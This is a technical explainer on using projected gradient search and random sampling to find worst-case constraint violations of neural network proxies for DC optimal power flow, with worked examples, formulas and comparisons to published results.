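# Gradient search for the worst-case constraint violations of learned optimisation models

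## Learned optimisation models and what their worst-case violation means

In an optimisation problem one looks for the cheapest decision, or the best by some other measure, that respects a set of limits. Many organisations solve the same problem again and again with different numbers in it. A grid operator, for instance, decides every few minutes how much each power station should generate. The power stations and the lines stay where they are, and the demand changes. Mathematicians call this a parametric optimisation problem and write it as a mapping from an input $x$ (here the demand) to the best decision:

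$$y^*(x) = \arg\min_y \; f_x(y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad h_x(y) = 0, \;\; g_x(y) \ge 0$$

Here $f_x$ is the cost, $h_x$ collects the equations the decision has to satisfy, and $g_x$ collects the limits. An optimisation solver computes $y^*(x)$ anew for every $x$. A learned optimisation model, which much of the literature calls an optimisation proxy, is a neural network that predicts the decision directly from the input. Engineers solve the problem for some thousands of inputs and train the network on the pairs of inputs and solutions.

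Learned optimisation models are attractive because they are fast. Van Hentenryck (2025), in *Optimization Learning*, gives the example of an operator who wants to know the risks to the grid over the next 24 hours. US operators run their dispatch problem every five minutes, so a single scenario takes 288 solves, or about 15 minutes, and a useful risk display needs thousands of scenarios. A learned model takes about 5 seconds per scenario. On the largest grids it handles about 25,000 instances a second on one graphics processor, which would take a commercial solver more than a day on one ordinary processor. Other gains are smaller but still large. Chen, Knueven and Jones (2026), in *A hard-constrained NN learning framework for rapidly restoring AC-OPF from DC-OPF*, report a 40-fold speed-up with extra cost below 1%. They give the constraint violation as an average, as is usual, of around $10^{-4}$.

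The network is fast, but it is a regression, so nothing forces its output to satisfy the constraints. Van Hentenryck reports that a plain network tested on six grids of 300 to 30,000 nodes satisfied the requirement that supply equal demand in 0% of cases. A repair step after the network can move the prediction to a nearby decision that satisfies the constraints. *Compact Optimality Verification for Optimization Proxies* (2024) includes this step in its definition of a proxy. If the repair covers every constraint, violations disappear and the remaining concern is excess cost. If there is no repair, or it covers only some constraints, violations remain possible, and someone has to find out how large they can get.

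### The running case: DC optimal power flow

Most of the published experiments concern optimal power flow (OPF), the problem of choosing generator outputs that meet demand at the lowest cost within the limits of the grid. The full nonlinear problem is called AC-OPF. The simplest version, DC-OPF, is a linear approximation that holds voltages constant and ignores losses, although it underlies most US electricity markets.

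The input is a vector $p_d$ with the demand at each node of the grid (engineers say "bus"). The output is a vector $p_g$ with the setting of each generator. Nellikkath, Chatzivasileiadis and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Exact Verification of Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Optimal Power Flow*, write the problem in four lines:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\min_{p_g} \;\; & c^\top p_g \\
\text{subject to} \;\; & \mathbf{1}^\top p_g = \mathbf{1}^\top p_d && \text{(power balance)} \\
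& p_g^{\min} \le p_g \le p_g^{\max} && \text{(generator limits)} \\
& |\Phi (p_g - p_d)| \le p_f^{\max} && \text{(line limits)}
\end{aligned}
$$

The vector $c$ holds each generator's cost per unit of output. Power balance means that total generation equals total demand. The power transfer distribution factor matrix $\Phi$ converts the surplus or deficit at every node into the flow on every line, and $p_f^{\max}$ is the most each line can carry.

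Write $\hat p_g$ for the network's prediction. Each constraint then has a violation, which is a number that anyone can compute from the input and the prediction:

$$
\begin{aligned}
v_{\text{balance}}(p_d) &= |\mathbf{1}^\top \hat p_g - \mathbf{1}^\top p_d| \\
v_{\text{gen}}(p_d) &= \max_i \, \max(\hat p_{g,i} - p_{g,i}^{\max}, \;\; p_{g,i}^{\min} - \hat p_{g,i}, \;\; 0) \\
v_{\text{line}}(p_d) &= \max_e \, \max(|\Phi(\hat p_g - p_d)|_e - p_{f,e}^{\max}, \;\; 0)
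\end{aligned}
$$

If a generator can produce at most 100 MW and the network sets it to 112 MW, the generator violation is 12 MW. If demand is 1,000 MW and the predicted settings add up to 990 MW, the balance violation is 10 MW. None of the formulas contains the true optimum $y^*(x)$, so a search can evaluate the violation at millions of inputs without solving the optimisation problem.

The way engineers build the model partly determines which constraint it violates. In *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020) let one generator, the slack generator, make up the difference between demand and the other generators' predicted outputs. Power balance then always holds, but prediction errors tend to produce an impossible setting for the slack generator. In 18 of their 35 trained networks, the worst generator violation occurred there. Nellikkath and colleagues instead clip every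 output to its generator's limits, so those limits always hold but the power balance can fail. A violation of zero on one constraint may therefore only mean that the design has moved the error to another constraint.

### The worst case over an input domain

The worst-case violation is the largest violation the model produces anywhere in a chosen set of inputs, the input domain $\mathcal D$:

$$V = \max_{p_d \in \mathcal D} \; v(p_d), \qquad \mathcal D = \{\, p_d : 0.6\, p_d^{\text{nom}} \le p_d \le p_d^{\text{nom}} \,\}$$

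Both groups use this $\mathcal D$, a box in which each load varies independently between 60% and 100% of its nominal value. Venzke and colleagues stopped at 100% because DC-OPF often had no solution at higher demand.

$V$ depends on both the network and the box, and it can be very sensitive to the box. The worst inputs that Venzke and colleagues found lay at the box's boundary. When they narrowed the range of every load from 60–100% to 68–92%, the worst-case figures on the three grids they examined fell to less than a fifth of their original size. They therefore recommend training on a wider range of demand than the model will receive in use.

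This test differs from the usual test for adversarial examples in image classification. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) describes the image test, which starts from a test image with a known correct label and looks for a small change $\delta$, with $\|\delta\| \le \epsilon$, that makes the network choose another label. In the most common setting for CIFAR, a standard collection of small images, no pixel may change by more than 8/255 of its range, about 3%, and a human often cannot see the change. The OPF test allows any demand pattern in the box, including patterns far from every training example, because it has no starting point to stay close to. A load can change by as much as 40% of its nominal value. The OPF test also gives a result in megawatts, while the image test gives a yes or no for each image.

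### Why a low average error says little about the maximum

Training minimises the average error over sampled inputs, which can be small even when the worst error is large. Suppose a model is perfect on 9,999 inputs out of 10,000 and wrong by 100 MW on the last one. Its mean error is 0.01 MW. Correcting that one input would barely lower the training average, and would not lower it at all if the input was never sampled.

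Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022), in *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*, show the effect for a function of a single variable. They trained a network on 1,000 evenly distributed samples and got an average error of 0.0028, but the largest error was 0.19, nearly 70 times as much. They also prove that, to recover an unknown ReLU network (one built from the function $\max(0, z)$) to a given accuracy at *every* input, any algorithm needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of inputs. With 15 inputs, seven layers and modest weights, that number exceeds the estimated number of atoms in the universe. Accuracy on average needs only polynomially many samples. The theorem therefore rules out any general inference from a good average to a good maximum. However, it concerns the hardest function in a broad class, and Berner and colleagues leave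 open that knowledge of the particular problem could help. DC-OPF has a great deal of known structure, so the bound does not carry over to it directly.

There is direct evidence for power grids. By 2020 several groups had trained networks to solve OPF, with speed-ups of a hundredfold or more, but had checked the constraints only on test data. Venzke and colleagues were the first to study worst-case guarantees for such networks and to prove them over the whole domain. Dutta, Jha and colleagues (2017) had already computed guaranteed output ranges for ReLU networks in *Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks*, with controllers and image classifiers in mind. Venzke and colleagues took seven grids, drew 100,000 demand patterns for each, and trained five networks per grid, each with three hidden layers of 50 neurons. The table gives the generator violations in MW, averaged over the five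 networks.

| Grid | Maximum total load | Average on test inputs | Largest among all sampled inputs | Proved worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 buses | 315 | 0.07 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| 30 buses | 283 | 0.00 | 1.7 | 3.6 |
| 39 buses | 6,254 | 0.71 | 51.9 | 270.6 |
| 57 buses | 1,251 | 0.24 | 4.2 | 23.7 |
| 118 buses | 4,242 | 8.21 | 149.4 | 997.8 |
| 162 buses | 7,239 | 9.11 | 228.0 | 1,563.3 |
| 300 buses | 23,526 | 15.33 | 474.5 | 3,658.5 |

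On the 118-bus grid, the average violation is small, but the worst is about 120 times as large and equals nearly a quarter of the maximum total customer demand. It is also 6.7 times the largest violation found among 100,000 samples. This ratio rises with each increase in grid size, from 1.1 on the smallest grid to 7.7 on the largest.

These figures describe particular networks, and training can improve them. *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Minimising Worst-Case Violations in DC Optimal Power Flow* (2021) reports that penalising generator violations during training cut the proved worst-case violation by at least 25%.

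*Self-Certifying Primal-Dual Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Batch Economic Dispatch* (2025) notes that worst cases are often orders of magnitude beyond the average, and concludes that judging a model by them is overly pessimistic. This objection has some force when the input domain is a box, which lets every load vary independently. Real loads rise and fall together, and Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, build a correlation of 0.75 between loads into their training data for this reason. The worst input in a box may therefore be a pattern of demand that never occurs on a real grid. But the problem seems to be more with the choice of domain than with the use of the maximum. The method of Venzke and colleagues accepts any domain that linear inequalities can describe, so an operator who knows that certain patterns cannot occur can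 exclude them.

### Lower bounds and upper bounds

Nobody can evaluate the violation at every point of a continuous domain, so what one has in practice is a pair of numbers with $V$ somewhere between them. For any input $x$ in the domain,

$$v(x) \;\le\; V \;\le\; U$$

The left side is a lower bound. One input with a violation of 150 MW proves that the worst case is at least 150 MW, however that input was found, and checking it takes a single run of the network. The right side, $U$, is an upper bound, with a proof that no input in the domain causes a larger violation. A lower bound above the operator's tolerance is enough to reject a model, but accepting one requires an upper bound below the tolerance. A search that finds no bad input does not provide that upper bound, however long it runs.

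For the 57-bus grid, Venzke and colleagues found no line violation among the 100,000 sampled inputs. This gives only a lower bound of zero on the worst-case violation, which was already known because violations cannot be negative. They then proved an upper bound of zero, which means that the model does not overload a line for any input within the box.

When the two bounds meet, the worst case is known exactly, but often they do not. For a 793-bus grid, Nellikkath and colleagues trained a network whose balance violation averaged 0.27% of maximum load. After five hours of computation, they had established only that the worst case was between 29.71% and 61.76%, so the upper figure should not be reported as an observed violation. The same caution applies to AC-OPF, where Giraud and colleagues certify bounds far above the largest violations in their test data and attribute part of the difference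 to the looseness of the bounds.

Three methods produce these numbers. The simplest, random sampling, draws inputs from the domain, runs the network on each, and keeps the largest violation. Researchers often use Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads the draws evenly over the range of each load. Random sampling takes little compute and needs no access to the network's weights, but it gives only a lower bound on the worst-case violation.

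Exact verification turns the network and the violation formula into a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. A solver then raises the lower bound and lowers the upper bound until they meet. For the small networks in the table, the final solve took 1.4 minutes on average, after 3.4 minutes of preparation. For larger grids the solver can run out of time, as it did on the 793-bus grid.

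Gradient search, like sampling, gives only a lower bound, but it chooses each new input to increase the violation. It starts from some demand pattern, computes the direction in which the violation rises fastest, takes a step that way, returns to the box if the step has left it, and repeats. Dutta and colleagues had already paired such a search with a mixed-integer program in 2017. The search runs until it stops improving, and the solver then looks for any input that beats the result by more than a small margin $\delta$. If the solver finds one, the search resumes from there, and if it proves that none exists, the maximum is known to within $\delta$.

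## How projected gradient search works, step by step

Searching for a neural network's worst input uses the same calculation as training the network. During training, software calculates how the prediction error would change if each weight changed slightly, then adjusts the weights to reduce the error. During the search, the software keeps the weights fixed, calculates how the constraint violation would change if each demand changed slightly, and adjusts the demands to increase the violation.

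Chen, Tan and Deka (2018), in *Is Machine Learning in Power Systems Vulnerable?*, pointed out this symmetry in an early application to power systems. They took a single step along the gradient, whereas projected gradient search repeats such steps many times. For a network that forecasts a building's electricity load, the single step raised the average error from 5.29% to 25.90%, while changing the temperature settings by 0.35% and the occupancy figures by 2.44%.

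### The algorithm

In the steps below, $d$ is the vector of demands, $p(d)$ is the generation that the network predicts, and $v(d)$ is the violation of one chosen constraint.

1. Choose a constraint and write down its violation $v(d)$.
2. Choose a starting input $d_0$ in the box.
3. Run the network on the current input $d_t$ and compute $v(d_t)$. If this is the largest value so far, store it together with the input.
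4. Compute the gradient $\nabla v(d_t)$ with respect to the demands, holding the weights fixed.
5. Take a step of size $\lambda$ in that direction: $\tilde d = d_t + \lambda \nabla v(d_t)$.
6. Return to the box by clipping each demand to its own limits: $d_{t+1} = \min(\max(\tilde d, d^{\min}), d^{\max})$.
7. Go back to step 3, until a stopping rule applies. Then report the stored input and its violation.

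Nellikkath and colleagues use exactly the updates in steps 5 and 6 for DC-OPF.

The search stores the best input in step 3 because the violation can fall from one step to the next. The gradient describes the violation only near $d_t$, so a step of finite length can land on an input with a smaller violation. *Counterexample-guided repair* retrains a network on the bad inputs a search has found. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (2023) classes projected gradient searches as sound but not complete, which means that the violations they report are real but they can miss others.

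Step 6 is the "projection" in the name. Projecting means replacing a point outside the domain with the nearest point inside it. For a box, this takes very little computation, since each demand can be clipped separately. Tong, Zhu and colleagues (2025) note in *Optimization over Trained Neural Networks* that the time grows only in proportion to the number of inputs. For a domain with other linear limits, such as a cap on total demand, finding the nearest point means solving a small quadratic program at every step.

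The standard version of the algorithm comes from image classification, where the box has the same width in every direction. *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues, 2025) adapted it to boxes in which each input has its own lower and upper limit, as OPF requires.

If an operator wants loads to rise and fall together, a change of variables can sometimes keep the projection easy to compute. In *Compact Optimality Verification for Optimization Proxies*, each load equals its reference value times $(\alpha + \beta_i)$, where $\alpha$ is common to all loads and $\beta_i$ is an individual deviation of at most 5%. The range of $\alpha$ might be, for example, within 20% of one. The possible values of $\alpha$ and the $\beta_i$ form a box, although the resulting demand vectors do not. A search can therefore update $\alpha$ and the $\beta_i$ instead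 of the demands, and clip them to their ranges.

### The gradient for power balance and for a line

Only the gradient in step 4 depends on the constraint. Computing it requires the network's Jacobian $J$, whose entry $J_{ij}$ is the change in predicted generation at bus $i$ per unit increase in demand at bus $j$. Like Nellikkath and colleagues, we assume for simplicity that each bus has one generator and one load, so $J$ is square. Let $e$ be the vector of ones, so that $e^\top d$ is total demand.

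The imbalance between generation and demand is $r(d) = e^\top p(d) - e^\top d$. Suppose the demands change by a small amount $\delta$. The prediction then changes by $J\delta$, and the imbalance by

$$e^\top J \delta - e^\top \delta = (J^\top e - e)^\top \delta$$

so the gradient of $r$ is $J^\top e - e$. The violation is the absolute value $|r|$. It rises with $r$ when generation is too high and falls with $r$ when generation is too low, which brings in a sign:

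$$\nabla v_{\text{balance}}(d) = \operatorname{sign}(e^\top p - e^\top d)\,(J^\top e - e)$$

Entry $j$ of $J^\top e$ is how much total predicted generation rises, in MW, when demand at bus $j$ rises by 1 MW. If the model always balanced generation and demand, every entry would be 1. The gradient at each bus is the difference between this entry and 1. If generation is already too low, the search raises demand at buses where an extra 1 MW of demand adds less than 1 MW of predicted generation, and lowers demand where it adds more.

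For a line $l$, let $F_l$ be its row of the matrix $\Phi$, so that the flow is $F_l(p - d)$. The same small change $\delta$ alters the flow by $F_l(J - I)\delta$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. The size of the flow therefore has the gradient

$$\operatorname{sign}(F_l(p-d))\,(J - I)^\top F_l^\top$$

The line's limit is a constant, so it doesn't affect the gradient. For a generator's upper limit, the gradient of $p_i - p_i^{\max}$ is just row $i$ of $J$. In the models of Venzke and colleagues, the slack generator covers the demand that the other generators don't meet, so the gradient for its upper limit is $e$ minus the sum of the other generators' rows of $J$.

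Both the balance and the line formula have the form $\pm(J^\top w - w)$, with $w = e$ for the balance and $w = F_l^\top$ for the line. This matters in practice because software never has to build the whole matrix $J$. In a ReLU network, $J$ is a product of the weight matrices $W_k$ with diagonal matrices $D_k$ between them, which hold a 1 for each ReLU that is active at the current input and a 0 for each that is not. With three hidden layers,

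$$J = W_4 D_3 W_3 D_2 W_2 D_1 W_1$$

Backpropagation, the routine that computes gradients in training, starts from $w$ and multiplies by the transposes of these matrices one at a time, from the output back to the input, which gives $J^\top w$. This takes about as much computation as running the network once more.

The network that Nellikkath and colleagues trained for a 300-bus grid has 199 demands as inputs, three hidden layers of 50 neurons and 57 outputs, so one run takes about 18,000 multiplications. Without backpropagation, one would have to change each demand slightly in turn and run the network 200 times to get the same gradient.

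When the network clips a generator's output to its limit, that output no longer changes with demand, so its row of $J$ is zero. If every generator is at its upper limit and demand exceeds their combined output, all of $J$ is zero and the balance gradient is $e$. This is correct, because each extra megawatt of demand then adds a megawatt to the violation.

### An example with two demands

A grid small enough to work by hand shows both what the search can do and how it can fail. Two demands each lie between 0.6 and 1, in arbitrary units, and $s$ is their sum. A network predicts total generation of

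$$0.02 + s - 0.5\max(0,\, s - 1.6)$$

Up to a total demand $s$ of 1.6, the network generates 0.02 too much. Beyond 1.6, its output rises by only half of any further increase in demand, so a shortage develops. The constraint is power balance, and the violation is $|0.02 - 0.5\max(0, s-1.6)|$.

The search starts from the demands (0.9, 0.85) with a step size of 0.1. Total demand is 1.75 and the network predicts total generation of 1.695, so the violation is 0.055. The ReLU is active, so total generation rises by 0.5 for each unit increase in either demand, and $J^\top e = (0.5, 0.5)$. Subtracting $e$ gives $(-0.5, -0.5)$. Generation is below demand, so the sign is negative and the gradient is $(0.5, 0.5)$. One step adds 0.05 to each demand.

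| Step | Demands | Total demand | Predicted generation | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.90, 0.85) | 1.75 | 1.695 | 0.055 |
| 1 | (0.95, 0.90) | 1.85 | 1.745 | 0.105 |
| 2 | (1.00, 0.95) | 1.95 | 1.795 | 0.155 |
| 3 | (1.00, 1.00) | 2.00 | 1.820 | 0.180 |

The third step leads to (1.05, 1.00), and clipping brings the first demand back to 1, so the search reaches the corner (1, 1). Every further step points out of the box, and clipping undoes it. The shortage of 0.18 at this corner is the true maximum, because the shortage grows with total demand and total demand cannot exceed 2.

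If the search starts instead from (0.7, 0.7), total demand is 1.4, the prediction is 1.42 and the violation is 0.02. The ReLU is inactive here, so generation rises one for one with demand and $J^\top e = (1, 1) = e$. The gradient is therefore exactly zero, and the search never moves, whatever the step size. It returns a worst violation of 0.02, when the true figure is nine times as large.

This happens from many starting points, because the flat part, where total demand is at most 1.6, covers half of the box. In a thin strip between 1.6 and 1.64, generation still exceeds demand, but by less than 0.02. A search that starts in this strip increases the violation by *lowering* demand, so it moves into the flat part and stops. About 60% of starting points end at a violation of 0.02, and 40% reach 0.18. The usual remedy for such local maxima is to restart from other inputs.

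Dropping the absolute value and running two searches helps with some of these starts. One search maximises generation minus demand, and the other maximises demand minus generation. The second climbs to the corner from anywhere in the strip, because enlarging the small surplus there would lower its objective. It still cannot leave the flat part, where the imbalance is constant.

### Why the search should follow a signed margin

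The definition of the objective can cause the same kind of flatness, even when the network responds to its inputs. The line violation is usually defined as $\max(0, |\text{flow}| - \text{limit})$. Suppose a line with a limit of 100 MW carries 80 MW at the starting input, and one more megawatt of demand at some bus adds 0.5 MW to the flow. The violation is zero before and after this change, so its gradient is zero and the search stops at once, although raising that demand by more than 40 MW might overload the line.

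The cure is to leave out the outer maximum and search on the signed margin

$$m(d) = |F_l(p - d)| - p_{f,l}^{\max}$$

which is −20 MW at the start of this example and has a gradient of 0.5 for the bus in question. The search can now make progress while the line is still within its limit. It also answers the original question, because

$$\max_d \max(0, m(d)) = \max(0, \max_d m(d))$$

One can apply the cut-off at zero once, at the end. A negative final margin is more informative than a zero because it gives the distance between the limit and the worst flow the search reached.

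The cut-off form probably comes from training. Giraud and colleagues, for example, add the square of $\max(0, \text{overshoot})$ to the training loss as a penalty. Such a penalty should have no gradient inside the limits, because training has nothing to correct there. A search, however, tries to find violations, and most of its starting points may well be inputs at which the constraint holds.

Nellikkath and colleagues write the line objective of their search with the cut-off. On the 300-bus grid, the largest line violation in their data was 0.00% of line capacity. The objective has no gradient at such starting points, so the search could not move and returned the same 0.00%. This did no harm here, because the exact solver then proved that the true worst case was also 0.00%. However, the search would have returned the same figure if a line had been badly overloaded elsewhere in the box. On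 the other three grids, the data already contained overloaded lines, so the search had a gradient to follow, at least for those lines.

Engineers who test control systems have long used signed margins, which they call robustness. Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, give the example of a simulated car whose speed must stay at or below 120 during the first 20 seconds. The search chooses seven throttle settings and three brake settings, each within its own range, so the input domain is again a box. Their margin is positive when the limit holds, the opposite of the sign convention above. One set of inputs gives a peak speed just under the limit and a margin of +0.42. Another breaks the limit and gives −0.21. If every positive margin were replaced by zero, the near miss would score the same as a run far below the limit. Their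 search uses a language model to propose inputs and needs no gradient, but it also relies on the margin to distinguish near misses from safer runs.

The same distinction appears among the "differentiable logics" that Flinkow and colleagues compare, which translate a logical requirement into a number that training can improve. DL2 gives every satisfied requirement the value zero, while signal temporal logic, used in the car example, allows any positive or negative number. Either may work for training, but only signal temporal logic gives a search a gradient to follow where the requirement is already satisfied.

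The choice of objective made a large difference in one attack on an image classifier. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, used the classifier's training loss, cross-entropy, as the objective. The classifier was so confident that the gradient of this loss was zero for almost every pixel, and the attack achieved little. Dividing all of the classifier's scores by a constant restored the gradient without changing any of its decisions, and the attack then succeeded far more often. An older alternative objective is the highest score among the wrong labels minus the score of the right one. This is also a signed margin, negative while the classifier is right and positive once it is wrong.

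A signed margin removes only the flatness caused by the cut-off. It makes no difference to a search starting from (0.7, 0.7) in the two-demand example, because the network produces a constant imbalance around that point.

### Where to start

Nellikkath and colleagues computed the violation for each of the 10,000 demand patterns they had from building and testing the model, then ran the search from the 50 worst. This takes almost no extra computation, and it would work very well in the two-demand example, because any input with total demand above 1.68 has a violation above 0.02 and so ranks ahead of the whole flat part. Such inputs make up about a third of the box, so even a few dozen random samples would almost certainly include one, and the search from there reaches the corner.

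Because the search starts from the worst known input and keeps the largest violation it finds, its result can never be smaller than the worst violation already in the data set. The results should therefore be judged by how far the search exceeds that violation, not merely by whether it does.

The 50 worst inputs may resemble one another, however. If they all lie on the same slope, all 50 searches end at the same peak. Random starts are more spread out, but many of them lead to no serious violation. Tong and colleagues begin from one uniformly random point and later restart from random perturbations of the best point so far. *Compact Optimality Verification for Optimization Proxies* draws a set of starting points from the domain, and also proposes dividing the domain into subregions and searching each one separately, which keeps the searches apart. A tester can use both the worst inputs and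 random points as starts, which seems the sensible default when each search takes little compute.

Restarts usually add little computing time, because the runs do not depend on one another. Software can stack the starting inputs as rows of one matrix and push them through the network together, which suits graphics processors. The searches in *Compact Optimality Verification for Optimization Proxies* ran in parallel across 200 threads. An example configuration from MathWorks for α,β-CROWN, a widely used neural network verifier, specifies 10,000 gradient-search restarts.

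### Step size and stopping

Multiplying the gradient by the step size $\lambda$ gives the change in demand, and no single value of $\lambda$ suits every network. In the two-demand example, reaching the corner takes three steps with a step size of 0.1 but would take 300 with 0.001. Too large a step can jump over a narrow peak or move the input from one side of the box to the other.

The right step size depends on the length of the gradient, which varies enormously between networks. Tong and colleagues ran 1,000 iterations on a network with 1,000 inputs, six hidden layers and random weights. Step sizes of 5 and 50 were too small for the search to converge well, and 50,000 was too large. Even 5 is far larger than the 0.001 that others use. The step size has to be larger in a deep network with small weights because the gradient shrinks at every layer.

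One way to avoid this problem is to use only the sign of each gradient entry, so that every demand moves by the same fixed amount whatever the gradient's length. This is standard in image-classifier attacks that limit the change to each pixel. In the two-demand example, sign steps of 0.1 reach the corner in two steps. Loads on a real grid differ greatly in size, so it makes sense to measure each one as a fraction of its range first. Otherwise, a step that suits a city's load would move a village's load across its entire range.

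Another way is to start with large steps and reduce them when progress stalls. The rule in *Compact Optimality Verification for Optimization Proxies* is simple. The step size starts at 0.001 and falls by a factor of ten if ten iterations bring no improvement. The search ends after 20 iterations in a row without improvement, or after 500 in total. (The objective there is excess cost, so the gradient also has to include that of the optimal cost.)

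Croce and Hein developed a more elaborate rule, Auto-PGD, after finding that attacks with a fixed step size tended to level off after a few iterations, well below the best achievable value. The first step size equals the full width of the allowed box. At set checkpoints the algorithm halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the objective, or if the best value has not improved since that checkpoint and the step size was not changed there. After each halving the search returns to the best point so far, because short steps are only useful near a good point. With a budget of 100 iterations, the first checkpoint comes at iteration 22 and later ones follow at shorter and shorter intervals, so the search explores widely at first and refines later. Each move also keeps a quarter of the previous one as momentum. With cross-entropy as the objective,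 Auto-PGD did better than the best of six fixed-step variants on 32 of 43 classifiers. The average margin was small, with 54.0% of images still correctly classified under Auto-PGD and 54.8% under the fixed-step variant that most often did best.

Tong and colleagues use the structure of ReLU networks instead. The gradient is constant within a linear region, a part of the input domain where the same ReLUs are active. Their method estimates how far the input can move along the gradient before some ReLU switches on or off, and lengthens the step if it would otherwise cover too few regions. The estimate can double the computation per step. The method was worth the extra computation in networks with six or eight hidden layers but did worse than the plain step in networks with two. The OPF networks in the experiments so far have three, so it is unclear whether the method would help there.

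Stopping rules are based on progress rather than the size of the gradient, because a small gradient does not reliably indicate a maximum. The gradient shrinks towards zero near a smooth peak, but in the two-demand example it is $(0.5, 0.5)$ at the true maximum and zero at a point with a ninth of the violation. Tong and colleagues make the same observation about ReLU networks in general. The gradient is constant within a linear region, so it does not shrink as the search approaches a peak, and the peaks lie where regions meet or at the edge of the box.

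### One search per constraint, or one for the largest violation

A grid has one power balance but many lines, so there are two ways to search for the worst line violation. One is to run a separate search for each line. The other is to run a single search on the largest margin among all lines, using the gradient of whichever line is worst at the current input. In principle both have the same maximum, because the order of maximising over lines and inputs doesn't matter.

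For a local search the difference can be large. Suppose that at the starting input line A is 5 MW over its limit and cannot get any worse, while line B is 2 MW under its limit but could reach 30 MW over. A search on the largest margin follows A and stops at 5 MW, whereas a separate search on B's signed margin can start climbing. If the margin were cut off at zero, the separate search would also fail, because B starts within its limit.

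Separate searches also show the operator which lines are at risk, and by how much, but they require many runs. The 300-bus grid has 411 lines, and treating each direction of flow separately, which removes the absolute value, makes 822 objectives. With 50 starts each, that is 41,100 runs. The largest grid that Nellikkath and colleagues examined has 4,582 lines and would need about 458,000. To reduce the number of runs, a tester can rank the lines by their largest margin in the sampled data and search only the highest-ranked ones, but this could leave out a line that looks safe in every sample.

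In *Generating adversarial inputs for a graph neural network model*, Parker (2026) ran two separate searches for each bus of a 14-bus AC grid, one for each sign of the error, for a total of 28. These searches used an interior-point solver instead of projected gradient steps.

The units matter if the search combines constraints in a single objective. A 20 MW overload is trivial on a line that carries 2,000 MW and serious on one that carries 50 MW, but a maximum taken in megawatts tends to select the large lines. Nellikkath and colleagues report line violations as a percentage of each line's capacity, and dividing each margin by that capacity before taking the maximum puts the search on the same scale.

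## Theory: what random sampling can and cannot find

Suppose a tester draws $n$ inputs at random, runs the network on each, and finds no violation. If a fraction $q$ of all inputs causes a violation, one random input misses them with probability $1-q$, and $n$ independent inputs all miss them with probability

$$(1-q)^n$$

With 10,000 inputs and $q$ = 0.03%, this probability is 5%, and it is smaller for any larger $q$. So if 10,000 samples show no violations, we can say with 95% confidence that violations have a probability below about 0.03%. For $n$ samples, the limit is roughly $3/n$.

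The same argument works when the samples do contain violations. Chen and Zhou (2008), in *Order Statistics and Probabilistic Robust Control*, apply it to the largest value in a sample. Take the size of violation that exactly a fraction $q$ of inputs exceeds. The sampled maximum can fall short of it only if all $n$ samples do, which again has probability $(1-q)^n$. After 10,000 samples, one can therefore be 95% confident that at most 0.03% of inputs cause a larger violation than the largest one seen. To keep the chance of error below $\delta$, the tester needs

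$$n \ge \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\ln(1/(1-q))}$$

samples, and *Constrained Optimal Synthesis and Robustness Analysis by Randomized Algorithms* (2008) gives this number as necessary as well as sufficient. The formula contains neither the number of demands nor the size of the network, so a grid of 30,000 buses needs no more samples than a grid of 30.

Whether 0.03% is small depends on how often the operator uses the model. An operator who dispatches every five minutes makes about 105,000 decisions a year, so a violation with this probability would occur about 30 times a year. Lowering the limit to one violation a year takes about 315,000 samples without a violation, or 13 seconds of computing at the 25,000 instances a second that Van Hentenryck reports.

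The guarantee holds only for inputs not used to build the network, because training reduces the errors at the training inputs in particular. Nellikkath and colleagues drew 10,000 inputs per grid but used 7,000 for training and 1,000 for validation. The remaining 2,000 support a limit of 0.15%, five times weaker than if all 10,000 had been held out.

### Frequency and severity

The calculation limits how often a larger violation can occur, but not how large it can be. Two networks can both pass 10,000 samples even if, on inputs that were not sampled, one exceeds a limit by 1 MW and the other by 1,000 MW. Giraud and colleagues say they go beyond test data because it may miss the rare inputs where violations are most severe. Venzke and colleagues confirmed that this happens. On the larger grids, the worst-case violations they proved were several times the largest found by sampling.

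Random sampling works well for finding large violations when there are few demands. The output of a ReLU network is continuous, so an input with a very large violation is surrounded by others with fairly large ones, and a sample can land among those. As the number of demands grows, this neighbourhood shrinks to almost none of the box. Suppose the violation stays large as long as every demand is in the top tenth of its range. A random input meets this condition with probability $10^{-3}$ on the 9-bus grid, which has three demands, and $10^{-199}$ on the 300-bus grid, which has 199.

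### Total demand hardly varies in a random sample

Total demand shows the effect in a less extreme form. Assume that 199 demands have the same nominal size and that each varies independently and uniformly between 60% and 100% of it. A single demand then has a mean of 80% and a standard deviation of $40/\sqrt{12}$ = 11.5 percentage points. In the total, high and low values mostly cancel, and the standard deviation falls to

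$$\frac{11.5}{\sqrt{199}} \approx 0.8 \text{ percentage points}$$

The box allows totals from 60% to 100%, but only two or three of 10,000 samples have a total below 77% or above 83%. A total above 85% turns up less than once in a billion samples, and the probability of a total above 90% is below $10^{-35}$.

Equal demands are a simplification. On a real grid, a few cities account for much of the load, so variations in individual loads cancel out less. If the loads were so unequal that they behaved like 50 equal ones, the standard deviation of total demand would double to 1.6 points, and 10,000 samples would cover about 74% to 86%. Baù, Perbellini and Grillo (2025), in *A Principled Framework to Evaluate Quality of AC-OPF Datasets for Machine Learning*, state more generally that the relative spread of total demand shrinks with the square root of the number of loads, provided no single load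 dominates. They add that the problem remains when points are drawn uniformly from a more complicated region, with limits on combinations of loads, because total demand is also close to its central value in most of that region's volume.

If the network were linear over the whole box, the imbalance or the flow on a line would be a weighted sum of the demands, and the same cancelling would affect it. With $m$ demands of equal weight, the sum at the worst corner is $\sqrt{3m}$ standard deviations from its value at the centre, which is 3 for three demands and 24 for 199. With 199 demands, the largest of 10,000 samples is typically just under 4 standard deviations out, about 16% of the way to the value at the corner. Ten times as many samples would bring it to 18%. A gradient search on the same linear function goes straight to the corner.

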